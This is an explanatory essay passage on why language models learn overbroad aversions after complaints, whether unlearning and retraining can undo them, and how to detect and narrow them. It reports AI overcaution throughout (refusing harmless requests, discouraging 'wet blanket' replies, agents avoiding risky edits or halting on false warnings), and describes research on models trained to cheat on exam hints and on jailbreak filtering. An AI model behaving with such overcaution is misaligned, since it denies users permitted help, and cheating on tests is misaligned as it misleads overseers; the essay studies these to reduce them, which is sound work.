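When an assistant refuses a harmless request, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had helped. The user may complain or rephrase, which shows that the refusal was unwelcome but not that helping was safe. Similarly, the simplified reward for Cursor's Tab gives a suggestion that isn't shown the same score whether the user would have accepted or rejected it.

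This applies less to aversions that take the form of criticism. If an assistant finds imaginary flaws in a business plan, the user can object to them, and the objection can be evidence of the mistake. That evidence only helps if the agent or the company acts on it.

A deployed model also differs from Prasad's agents because it doesn't choose its situations. The agents could stay away from the corridor, but users keep sending an assistant the requests it refuses. *Hot Stove Effect* describes something similar in people, whose friends and bosses get them to try things they would otherwise avoid. The model controls only its answer, and because it usually picks its words partly at random, it will sometimes help anyway.

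How much this matters depends on the number of requests. If a million users a day ask for something that the model agrees to once in 595 requests, it will help about 1,700 of them, and the company could learn from the results. A single user who asks once a day would wait more than a year and a half on average for the model to agree. An aversion in a personal memory file could last far longer than an equally strong one in weights that millions of people share, unless the user notices it and edits the file.

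Developers can also produce the missing evidence themselves, which is the strongest objection to applying the hot stove effect to language models. They can collect the refused requests, generate many answers to each, have people or other models grade them, and train on the good ones. No user has to take a risk, and the model's reluctance doesn't matter if someone else writes the answers.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) shows the same problem in the opposite direction. Its models never gave up on problems they could not solve, so training had no instances of giving up to reward. The researchers took failed attempts, cut off the wrong final answer and inserted a statement that the model could not solve the problem. Training then gave the inserted refusal a reward of 0 and the wrong answer −1. Inserting helpful answers after mistaken refusals should work the same way, though this study didn't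 test that.

Exploration during training can reduce over-refusal more directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that safety-trained reasoning models refuse too much partly because they can't explore a potentially harmful line of reasoning and then step back from it. The paper's training method rewarded a model both for exploring such lines in its private reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. In effect, the model could examine what it would otherwise have avoided before deciding whether to refuse. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, had the lowest over-refusal of a wide range of models without becoming less safe.

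Forced evidence works best when the feared outcome would show up in a test of reasonable size. If a company fears that a helpful answer will be wrong one time in ten, a few hundred graded answers can show whether it is right. If it fears a disaster once in a million answers, it needs about three million answers without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. For harms that rare, developers may have to leave the aversion in place without learning whether it was justified.

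## Whether a learned aversion can be undone

A company that finds a mistaken aversion can wait for it to fade, train against it, or go back to a model that never had it. Each option tests one of the three strengths of "irreversible". The company can remove an aversion written in its rules or memory notes by deleting the text. It is harder to know whether an aversion in the weights can be undone.

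### Fading during later training

An aversion in a deployed model's weights can fade only if the company trains the model further, for example to add skills for the next release.

Further fine-tuning often erodes what earlier fine-tuning added. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained further in this way tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. They called this tendency elasticity and found that it was stronger in larger models.

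Models seem to lose a learned behavior faster when they learned it from a narrow set of examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained two small open models to give safe answers to harmful requests, then trained them on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The models became less safe, and did so faster when the earlier safe answers had all followed one template than when they had varied in style.

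Their theory attributes this to a "rebound force" that pulls the model back. In the simplest version, its size at each word of an answer is

−p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bⱼ²

Here p is the probability that the finished answer will be safe, aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next word among safe answers, and bⱼ are the corresponding probabilities among unsafe answers. Suppose p is 0.9 and unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten possible words. If safe answers always continue with the same word, the force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If safe answers are also spread evenly over ten words, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about a tenth as strong.

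The theory predicts that the effect of one correction repeated many times would fade quickly under unrelated training, because such data is about as narrow as training data can be. But Huang and colleagues tested only whole datasets.

An aversion is less likely to fade if the examples that taught it stay in the training data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that had learned a new trait but lost some general ability. Training them on general material afterwards restored the ability but weakened the trait, while mixing that material in from the start preserved both. A company that trains every release on the same complaint would therefore keep teaching the aversion.

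### What unlearning experiments show

Research on unlearning is a good test of the second strength, resistance to deliberate retraining. Many unlearning methods use negative updates to stop a model from producing particular material. Researchers then retrain the model briefly and measure how much of that material it produces again.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used six main methods to remove computer code and abstracts of scientific papers from what several models had learned, including Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. They then retrained the models on no more examples than they had removed. They call forgetting reversible if retraining nearly restores the original accuracy on the removed material, and catastrophic if the removal also made accuracy on other material collapse.

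The researchers also used four measures to look for changes inside the models. The first tracked the main direction in which a layer's activations vary, and the second tracked how far the activations had shifted. The third compared the overall pattern of activations before and after, and the fourth estimated how sensitive the model's predictions were to each weight.

A single request to remove a whole set of texts was easy to reverse. Gradient ascent, the simplest kind of negative update, lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the removed texts from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the step size. With several methods, one training pass through those texts brought accuracy back to about 77%. Measures of the model's internals had barely changed.

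The researchers then made 100 requests in a row. Each cell in the table gives the gradient ascent result after the removals and then after retraining. The drift column gives the average shift in activations.

| Step size | Accuracy on removed material (originally 78.9%) | Accuracy on other material (originally 65.5%) | Internal drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
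| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0% → 2.1% | 0% → 1.8% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

All three models looked ruined after the removals, but two recovered completely with retraining. Even before retraining, internal drift distinguished those two from the third. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a random or destructive update can also move the weights a long way, so a large change doesn't prove that the removal was selective.

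The last row bears on the claim about heavily weighted events because, without clipping, extra weight acts like a larger step size. It shows that strong negative updates can do damage that brief retraining doesn't repair. But that damage took 100 requests, and it left the model able to do almost nothing rather than averse to a particular subject. Six requests at the same step size did less harm. Accuracy on the removed material fell to 36.3% and recovered to 70.5%, although a mathematics score that started at 39.6% recovered only to 18.4%.

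"Irreversible" here also means only that a small amount of retraining failed. Longer training might have worked.

Xu and colleagues found one case of removal that seemed both targeted and irreversible, though it wasn't very well targeted, since accuracy on other material fell to 51.4%. The method, which updates only the most influential weights, cut accuracy on the removed material to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But that retraining left out the removed texts, and in the main experiments as little as a tenth of those texts had been enough to restore performance.

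These results are evidence that a learned aversion can be undone. If penalties after a complaint make a model stop giving a certain kind of answer, the model probably still has the ability to give it, and a modest amount of training should restore the behavior. Spurious forgetting, in which a model keeps knowledge that it no longer uses, also supports this conclusion.

### Why a removed aversion can return

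The same reasoning applies when developers train an aversion away. They may only suppress it, in which case later training could bring it back.

In three stages, Huang and colleagues taught models a behaviour, reversed it with opposite examples, and then taught it again. The reversal was fast however long the first stage had lasted, and a few steps removed most of a broad tendency towards harmful answers. But the longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behaviour returned in the third. The researchers started the third stage with models that scored about the same as before the first, so the difference came from something the scores didn't measure. The pattern also held when they trained models to write with negative sentiment, which is closer to an aversion to praise. Similarly, Bouton describes rats that relearned an extinguished fear faster than they had first acquired it.

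*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a removed behaviour returns. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, on 2,000 examples, most of which taught it to cheat on exam questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows how often a hint turned a correct answer into the suggested wrong one. The rate was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after this training.

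| Removal method | After removal | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL, the researchers' own method, adds training on stored examples of cheating to GRPO. It cuts each example off partway and rewards the model for continuing to a correct answer. This teaches the model to recover after it has started to cheat, which ordinary reinforcement learning rarely requires once cheating has become uncommon. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, imitating correct answers held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of cheating.

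Some of the rise after unrelated training may have a cause other than relapse. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to ignore misleading cues, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. They began to follow the cues more often, but so did the original model, which had never been trained to ignore them. In the Gemma models, subtracting the original model's increase left no clear relapse. A company that sees an aversion return should therefore check whether the same update also makes an unaffected model more cautious.

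Even if a model behaves exactly like one that never had an aversion, that doesn't prove the aversion has gone. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched the English-only model's, even on Korean text. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

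Lee and colleagues trained a new network with random starting weights on the same outputs, a process called distillation, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. It had copied the behaviour but not the hidden ability. They also tested a version that starts from a partly randomised copy of the model. At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much computing power.

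Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models. If they first trained the original model to stop showing an aversion, the smaller model would probably not inherit any part that remained hidden. If they distilled the model before noticing the aversion, they would train the smaller model to copy it. These studies all used laboratory models and many examples, and none tested an aversion that came from a single complaint, so they show how a trained behaviour can return but not how likely that is after one event.

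### Restoring the earlier model

If the company has a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the event, loading it is the simplest way to restore the model exactly. This brings back every weight, so the model doesn't need to relearn anything.

If the company plans to continue training, it also needs the optimizer state. An optimizer is the part of the training program that decides each weight change, and common ones use running averages of past gradients. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) found that these averages can carry the influence of earlier examples without visibly affecting the model's answers. Later training can then cause that influence to appear in the answers, even if it doesn't include those examples.

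Another possibility is to repeat the training without the complaint. Abdullah X tested this in *Unlearning at Scale* (2025). His system logs the examples in each small batch, along with the random seed, the learning rate and the timing of each weight update. To delete an example, it returns to a checkpoint from before the example's first use and repeats the training from there, replacing the example with a blank that has zero weight.

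X checked the result against a separate run that followed the same deletion rules. In Pythia-2.8B, a research model, all 2,775,208,960 stored values and the optimizer state matched exactly after he deleted 5% of the examples. The log took less than a thousandth of the space of one checkpoint. But developers have to start logging before training begins. He also tested the method only on single graphics processors with fixed software, while large companies train on many processors at once.

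Replay can also take almost as long as the original training, because it has to start where the example first appears. If an example appears m times at random points in a run, the expected share of the run to repeat is about m/(m + 1), which is half for one appearance and 95% for twenty. If all twenty appearances were in successive batches, the share would again be about half on average.

Replay has a further limit in products that learn from their users. X's training data were fixed, but Cursor collects new user reactions to each version of its models. If a complaint changed one version, it also affected the reactions that trained the next. Deleting only the complaint would leave that indirect influence in the data.

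Adapters avoid the need for replay. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while keeping the original weights fixed. If a complaint affected only the adapter, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but it also removes everything else the adapter learned. Systems such as SISA and S3T limit this loss by training separate components on separate portions of the data.

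Memory notes can be hard to remove completely. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), agents can keep recoverable derivatives of a deleted memory. If an agent has merged a complaint into other notes, deleting the original note doesn't remove what the agent learned from it. The survey also describes removing a memory across several independent agents as an unsolved problem.

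### What a rollback discards

Going back to an earlier checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since. If Cursor released a new Composer every five hours and noticed a problem after a week, a full rollback would undo more than 30 updates. A company that released a new model every few months might lose fewer updates but far more training.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use an old checkpoint without returning to it. They train the checkpoint on the unwanted material alone and record how its weights change. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the current model:

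repaired weights = current weights − α × (checkpoint after training on the material − checkpoint)

The number α controls the strength of the correction. The checkpoint matters because it shows how the material affects a model that hasn't yet learned it.

One of their tests resembles repairing an overbroad aversion, because the unwanted material had damaged knowledge the model already had. Training on false documents about well-known people and things had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. The subtraction raised it to 63.95%, recovering about 96% of the loss, while the best of the other methods reached 49.2%. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, the method recovered 84% of the loss when it used a checkpoint from just before training on the false documents, and 66% when it used one with about 3.5 trillion fewer tokens of training.

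This restoration is close but not exact, and it worked less well on another task when the checkpoint was very old. The company must also know which examples caused the problem. That would be easier than usual with a single well-documented complaint, although the experiments used whole sets of documents.

Complete removal can also take away too much. *Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of "machine unlearning", argues that a truly unlearned model must lose any ability it gained from the deleted data. If an assistant became more careful with files after it deleted the wrong one, erasing the event would erase the warranted caution along with the overbroad part. A company that wants to keep the warranted caution needs to narrow the aversion, which exact restoration can't do.

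### Whether the order of training makes exact removal impossible

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a method that uses only the examples to be forgotten, without knowing the order of earlier training, can't reliably produce the model that would have resulted from training without those examples.

They prove it for a simple linear model. Suppose two copies learn the same data in a different order and end up with slightly different weights. Gradient ascent on the unwanted examples then pushes each copy away from the answers it learned, and the push grows as its error grows. After t steps, the difference between the copies is

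Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where Δ₀ is the difference at the start, I is the identity matrix, and M depends on the step size and the unwanted examples. In a direction where M equals 0.1, the difference grows by 10% per step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. The copies can't both end up close to the same target.

The researchers then tested removing refusal from language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Each model went through four stages of training: following instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The first three always came in the same order, but the refusal stage could come first, second, third or last. Without that stage, all four versions would have the same training sequence, so a perfect removal method should turn them into the same model.

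The versions instead diverged within a few steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Refusals learned last were the slowest to disappear in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by 20 percentage points or more between versions.

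A recent aversion might therefore resist penalties more than an old one. Huang and colleagues still saw fast reversals immediately after training, possibly because they gave their models examples of the opposite behaviour, while Yu and colleagues only penalised refusals. That explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which rewarding the right answer worked better than punishing a wrong one, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

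The impossibility argument by Yu and colleagues applies only to methods that neither use the rest of the training data nor prepare for deletion in advance, so it doesn't rule out exact restoration through checkpoints or replay. Their proof also covers only linear models. The experiments with language models show divergence but don't prove that it is unavoidable.

Training "without the complaint" can also produce more than one model, depending on how the deleted examples are removed. When X closed the gaps they left in the batches instead of leaving blanks, he got different weights from the same remaining data. The choice matters for a legal or technical claim of exact deletion, but much less to a company repairing an aversion, because neither model would have learned anything from the complaint.

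## How to detect an aversion that is too broad

To find out how broad an aversion is, a tester sends the same requests to the current system and to the version from before the event. The first requests closely resemble the event, and later ones gradually resemble it less. They should include harmless requests that share the event's wording, and requests where the lesson applies but the wording is different. Comparing the responses to these two groups shows whether the system reacts to the problem or to the wording.

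Suppose an assistant gives a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine. The company decides that the assistant should decline such calculations and retrains it. A tester then sends both versions 200 requests of each kind, with these invented results:

| Requests | Should it refuse? | Share of all traffic | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a child's dose | Yes | 1% | 3% | 97% |
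| The same calculation without the words "child" or "dose" | Yes | 2% | 3% | 70% |
| Harmless questions with those words, such as where to record a child's vaccine doses | No | 2% | 1% | 55% |
| Other health questions, such as how to treat a blister | No | 10% | 1% | 12% |
| Everything else | No | 85% | 0% | 0% |

The aversion is too broad, and it follows the wording more than the topic. Refusals rose by 54 percentage points for harmless questions that use the same words but by only 11 for other health questions. The aversion is also too narrow in one way, because the assistant still does 30% of the calculations when the parent phrases them differently.

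Multiplying the rise in each category's refusal rate by that category's share of traffic gives the share of all requests that are newly refused. New refusals that the company wanted make up 2.28% of all requests, and mistaken ones make up 2.18%, so almost half of the new refusals are mistakes. Half of those mistakes come from the other health questions, because they are common even though their refusal rate rose only slightly.

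Two versions of a model usually differ by more than a single complaint, so the tester needs a control to isolate the complaint's effect. If the complaint is stored in a memory note, the tester can easily run the same model with the note deleted. If it was trained into the weights, the best control is a copy that received the same update without the complaint, which requires a second training run.

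Distance from the event can also be measured in the model's activations. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, plotted the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that harmless requests that sound harmful lie between the clearly safe and the clearly harmful ones. For each such request that the model refused, they subtracted more and more of the refusal direction until the model answered. The amount needed correlated at 0.63 with how far the request already lay along that direction. Activations can therefore roughly indicate which requests a model is close to refusing, but someone still has to judge which refusals are warranted.

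Output probabilities can give an earlier warning than refusals. While training a small model, Lu and colleagues added up the probability it gave to a fixed list of refusals. For an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms, the total reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, although the model's general answers were still good. A tester who read only the most likely answer would have missed this.

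### XSTest, OR-Bench and their successors

Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, the best-known test of over-refusal, in 2023. It has 250 handwritten prompts that sound dangerous but are safe, and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording. A model that refuses both prompts in a matched pair is probably reacting to the words, while a model that answers both isn't cautious enough. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts, which language models wrote by turning harmful requests into similar but harmless ones. Its size lets testers compare many topics, but machine-written prompts are more likely to include some that a careful person would refuse.

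In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open models, many of them a few years old, on both tests and on two others about social groups. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts. Airavata, which refused the most, also gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of harmful prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80% and 0.16%).

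Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two error rates across the 21 models, which came from different developers and differed in training data and methods. Lu and colleagues followed single models through safety training and saw refusals of harmful and harmless-sounding prompts rise together, with the latter passing 20%. These results seem to conflict, but only the second measures change within a model, so it is the better guide to what a correction after a complaint might do.

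An average refusal rate can hide an aversion to one subject. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset about social groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, declined to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Later tests also cover conversations and tool use. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced one set of single prompts and another of conversations with several turns, where an earlier message can make a later one sound worse than it is. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests tool-using agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a small change to the situation determines whether the agent should act or stop. The scoring checks separately what the agent wrote and whether it carried out the critical action, because an agent can announce that it is stopping after it has already acted.

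Xiao used 51 of these pairs to test the effect of an instruction to put restraint first. The agents did each task once as normal and once with a false warning in a document they had to read, then repeated both with the instruction added. With Gemini 3 Flash, the share of tasks that succeeded normally but failed because of the false warning rose from 9.8% to 86.3%. The success rate on tasks without a warning was 96% both times. A company that checked only ordinary tasks after adding such an instruction would have concluded that it did no harm.

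### How far over-refusal has fallen

Current Claude models rarely refuse harmless requests on Anthropic's own test. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results for sensitive but acceptable requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages.

| Model | Refused, model alone | Refused on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
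| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The claude.ai figures include the effect of the instructions that Anthropic puts before each conversation. All four models refused more with those instructions, so part of the remaining over-refusal comes from text that Anthropic could edit in minutes.

These rates are far below those of some older models. In Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison, Llama-3-8B, from 2024, refused 11.12% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Because the prompts differ, the size of the fall is uncertain. The decline has also been uneven. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* already gave 0.05% for Opus 4 and 0.08% for Opus 4.1 in 2025, and *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports a rise to 0.23% for Opus 4.5.

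That last comparison lists Opus 4.1 at 0.13%, which matches its rate in standard mode, while 0.08% is its average over two modes. Anthropic also revises the test between releases. To learn whether an event changed a model, a tester therefore has to rerun the old version with the same prompts and settings as the new one instead of copying its published score.

The low rates also leave out the product's filters. When one of Fable 5's filters caught a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, could answer instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by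 about 85% in August 2026 to reduce mistaken ones. A product can therefore refuse harmless requests often even if its model almost never does, so a breadth test has to use the whole product.

### Aversions that refusal rates don't show

A count of refusals misses the problem when a user's request goes to an older model, because the user still gets an answer. It also misses vague replies, reduced effort and criticism of good work. The notes about rigour that made Claude models find imaginary flaws in sound arguments might not have changed their XSTest scores.

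Testers can detect weaker effort by giving both versions tasks with checkable results and comparing success rates by topic. To detect excessive criticism, they need work that independent reviewers have found sound, and faulty work to confirm that the system still notices real errors. Evasion is harder to grade because a careful answer on a disputed subject may also contain many qualifications.

Anthropic uses other models to look for many such problems at once. For each model it audits, an investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. The investigator can play the user, supply tools and restart a conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores each session on several dozen traits, including over-refusal, evasiveness on controversial topics, condescension and being a "wet blanket" (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising).

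Fable 5.1 shows why the extra scores are useful. It had the lowest over-refusal rate of the recent Claude models, so a company that tracked only refusals would have seen an improvement. But on the wet-blanket measure, the audit rated its underlying model worse than Mythos 5, the previous model in its class.

Anthropic notes that the audit's scenarios are simulated, that most are in English, and that very long sessions get less coverage. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on which scenarios the company wrote. The judge was also a Claude model, and a judge that shares an aversion with the model it scores might not flag it.

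### Searching without a list of topics

People don't write tests for aversions they don't expect, so one option is to have the model produce the topics to test. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) wrote the opening words of a model's reply so that it would continue with a list of sensitive subjects. They then used each subject to prompt for more. For every new subject, they had the model write six requests about it and then answer them. They counted the subject as refused if at least half of these attempts failed.

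In a test on Tülu 3, whose developers had published its refusal training data, the crawler used 1,000 prompts and found 83% of the 36 kinds of request that the model had learned to refuse. Asking the model for a list found 77% with fewer prompts. But in a DeepSeek model, the crawler found politically censored topics that direct questions missed.

Its most relevant result concerns R1-1776, a version of that model that Perplexity retrained to remove the censorship. Perplexity's fixed set of test questions showed no remaining censorship, and the full model also passed when crawled. But when Rager and colleagues crawled a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely, political refusals reappeared. Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run, so a repaired model needs testing in the form users will get.

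To look for the effects of an event, a company could crawl the model versions from before and after it for topics they refuse, then compare the two lists. This would miss vague answers and harsh criticism.

Another method, model diffing, compares activations and doesn't depend on what the tester thinks to ask. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied it to pairs of models from different developers. They gave both models the same text and trained a third network, a crosscoder, to rebuild the activations of both from a common dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat features as shared, since a feature that helps to rebuild both models reduces its error more. The researchers therefore reserved some features for each model alone:

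error = |activations of A − rebuilt from A's own and shared features|² + |activations of B − rebuilt from B's own and shared features|²

A feature reserved for A can't help to rebuild B, so it has to describe something about A that the shared features don't cover.

The method was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. When used to compare OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, it found a feature specific to GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, although the search was not aimed at copyright. Strengthening or weakening the feature switched these refusals on or off.

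In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, the new design found more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good trade for safety checks, where missing a difference is worse than investigating a false alarm. Reviewing the candidates can still take a lot of work. One of their dictionaries reserved 5% of its 131,072 features for single models, which leaves at least 6,500 to review, although other models can do much of this.

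These comparisons were between whole models with different training histories. An aversion from one complaint would be a much smaller difference, and if the subject is rare in the training text, the crosscoder might not learn a feature for it.

### Monitoring in deployment

Real traffic covers topics that no tester thought of, but the overall refusal rate can hide a large change in one topic. Suppose an assistant gets a million requests a day and refuses 10,000 of them, or 1%. One topic makes up a thousandth of the traffic, and after an event, refusals on that topic jump from 1% to 55%. Total refusals rise by only 540 a day, which an ordinary change in what people ask about could easily hide. Within the topic, refusals go from 10 a day to 550, a clear increase. Companies therefore need to sort requests by topic before counting refusals.

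If many users rephrase a request right after a refusal and then get a good answer, the refusal was probably a mistake, although some of those users will have found a way around a sensible rule. Objections and abandoned sessions can also reveal unwanted criticism. Cursor's staff noticed Composer's habit of putting off risky edits, which involved no refusals, when the rate of edits fell.

The refusal rate can fall while the aversion stays as strong as before, because people who have learned that an assistant won't discuss a subject may stop asking. The company can check for this by replaying a fixed sample of old requests, with users' permission, through the old and new versions. It can also keep a small share of users on the old version for a while, so that both versions face the same changes in demand.

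### How much repetition is enough

A tester learns very little from sampling one prompt once, because a model's output is partly random. If a model refuses a request 20% of the time and nothing changes, a tester who asks once before an event and once after it will see an answer followed by a refusal in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases. Even with the six attempts per topic that Rager and colleagues used, at least three will fail about one time in ten if each attempt independently fails 20% of the time.

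Sampling the same prompt more times improves the estimate for that prompt but doesn't show how broad the aversion is, so measuring breadth requires many different prompts. In the invented medicine example, a sample of 200 requests gives the 12% refusal rate for other health questions a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

Using the same prompts before and after makes the comparison more sensitive. In Xiao's experiment, false warnings stopped GPT-5.4 27.5% of the time before the cautious instruction and 41.2% after it, and the margins of error overlap. But when Xiao compared the tasks with false warnings one by one, 17 succeeded only without the instruction and none succeeded only with it. If the instruction had made no difference, all 17 would have gone the same way about once in 65,000 experiments.

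The comparison so far shows a difference at only one moment. To show that the difference lasts, the tester has to repeat the whole comparison, including the control, in fresh sessions that contain none of the earlier conversation. When to repeat it depends on where the aversion is stored. If the weights are fixed and the agent has no memory, waiting changes nothing, so the comparison only needs repeating after each new release. An agent that rewrites its notes needs testing after a few days or weeks of normal use, since every rewrite can widen, narrow or delete the lesson.

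Each test should include some new prompts. If the company has trained the model on the old ones, good results may show only that it learned those prompts. To claim that an aversion resists retraining, a tester has to test after the retraining and again after later unrelated updates, because a behaviour that developers have trained away can come back.

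## How to narrow or prevent an overbroad aversion

A company can most easily limit the effects of a complaint before the system learns from it, because the company can still decide where the lesson should apply. Once a model has an overbroad aversion, the company has to weaken it for harmless requests while keeping it for the requests that justified it.

### Turning one complaint into examples with limits

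Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied how a model can learn from a single sentence of feedback, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. The model should follow it in those emails and nowhere else. Their method, C3PO, has four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of requests that the feedback might affect and writes examples of each. If a user wants only code in answers to Python questions, one example is a request for a basic queue class.
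2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, which look related but should get the same answer as before. One asks whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. An existing dataset supplies unrelated requests.
3. The model answers all the requests. Where the feedback applies, it then rewrites its answer to follow the feedback.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewritten answers to the originals. On the near misses and unrelated requests, the model trains on its own original answers, which discourages it from changing.

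The researchers tested C3PO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 100 pieces of feedback. The first score in the table measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (maximum 1). The second measures how much its behaviour changed elsewhere (ideally 0).

| Method | Following the feedback | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
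| DPO without the near misses and unrelated requests | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Even when prompted to use the feedback only where it was relevant, the model often applied it elsewhere. C3PO reduced this unwanted change by 70% but lost about a sixth of the improvement where the feedback applied. DPO alone did worst on both measures. A company that trained only on examples of the complaint would be doing something similar to DPO alone.

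One sentence of feedback was enough to change the weights here, but only because GPT-4 expanded it into a whole dataset, including nearly 2,000 requests that the feedback should not affect. The method also depends on GPT-4 correctly identifying where the feedback applies. Stephan and colleagues used only feedback meant for particular contexts. With a vague complaint, GPT-4 would have to guess, and training would then make the model apply that guess very consistently, so it is safer to ask the user where the complaint applies.

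C3PO trains a separate adapter for each piece of feedback. When two adapters were added together, the model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as it had followed each alone. A company could therefore keep a separate adapter for each complaint and remove any that turned out to be a mistake, although the test covered only ten pairs.

### Deciding which feedback to learn from

Real messages are messier than these sentences. SLIFT, the method that Li and colleagues developed for their mixed message about a factual error, a kitchen analogy and a poem, first splits each message into separate points. It then considers all the answers that would fully satisfy the original task and gives each point one of three labels:

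- Fix, if every one of those answers meets the point. The factual correction is an example.
- Spec, if only some of them do, as with the kitchen analogy.
- Null, if the point gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, because it is vague, contradictory or about something else.

One adapter, the Generalist, learns the Fix points as new default behaviour. A second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Spec points. It reads each new task and the Generalist's answer, then keeps the answer or suggests a change. Null points produce no training target, so an angry message with no usable content would not teach the model to avoid anything.

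In logs of real conversations, fewer than one in five points were labeled Fix and about 38% were labeled Null. Another model judged the feedback fully usable in only 50.4% of the real tasks, compared with 97.0% of tasks with simulated users. Experiments with simulated complaints may therefore make learning from users look easier than it is.

The Specialist also needed examples of when to do nothing. Without them, Ministral3-14B scored 57.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 69.7% with the full method and 65.9% before this training. Li and colleagues trained on up to 15,000 logged interactions, so their results show how to sort many complaints but don't measure the effect of a single complaint.

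The wording of a correction matters too: in the experiments with odd facts, introducing a surprising word with an explanation reduced its spread.

### Learning from one failure with a filter

A company may prefer to change a filter rather than the model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to produce harmful material it would normally refuse to produce. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on each. They then retrained an input filter on these variations and on harmless queries.

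Retraining the filter cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of more than 240, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants it was not trained on. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples. All five increased refusals of harmless queries, but retraining the filter increased them the least. The researchers had set the filter's blocking threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, which forced the filter to become more selective instead of just stricter. However, the harmless queries used in training and testing came from the same collection, so refusals might rise more with other users.

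### Repairing a model that refuses too much

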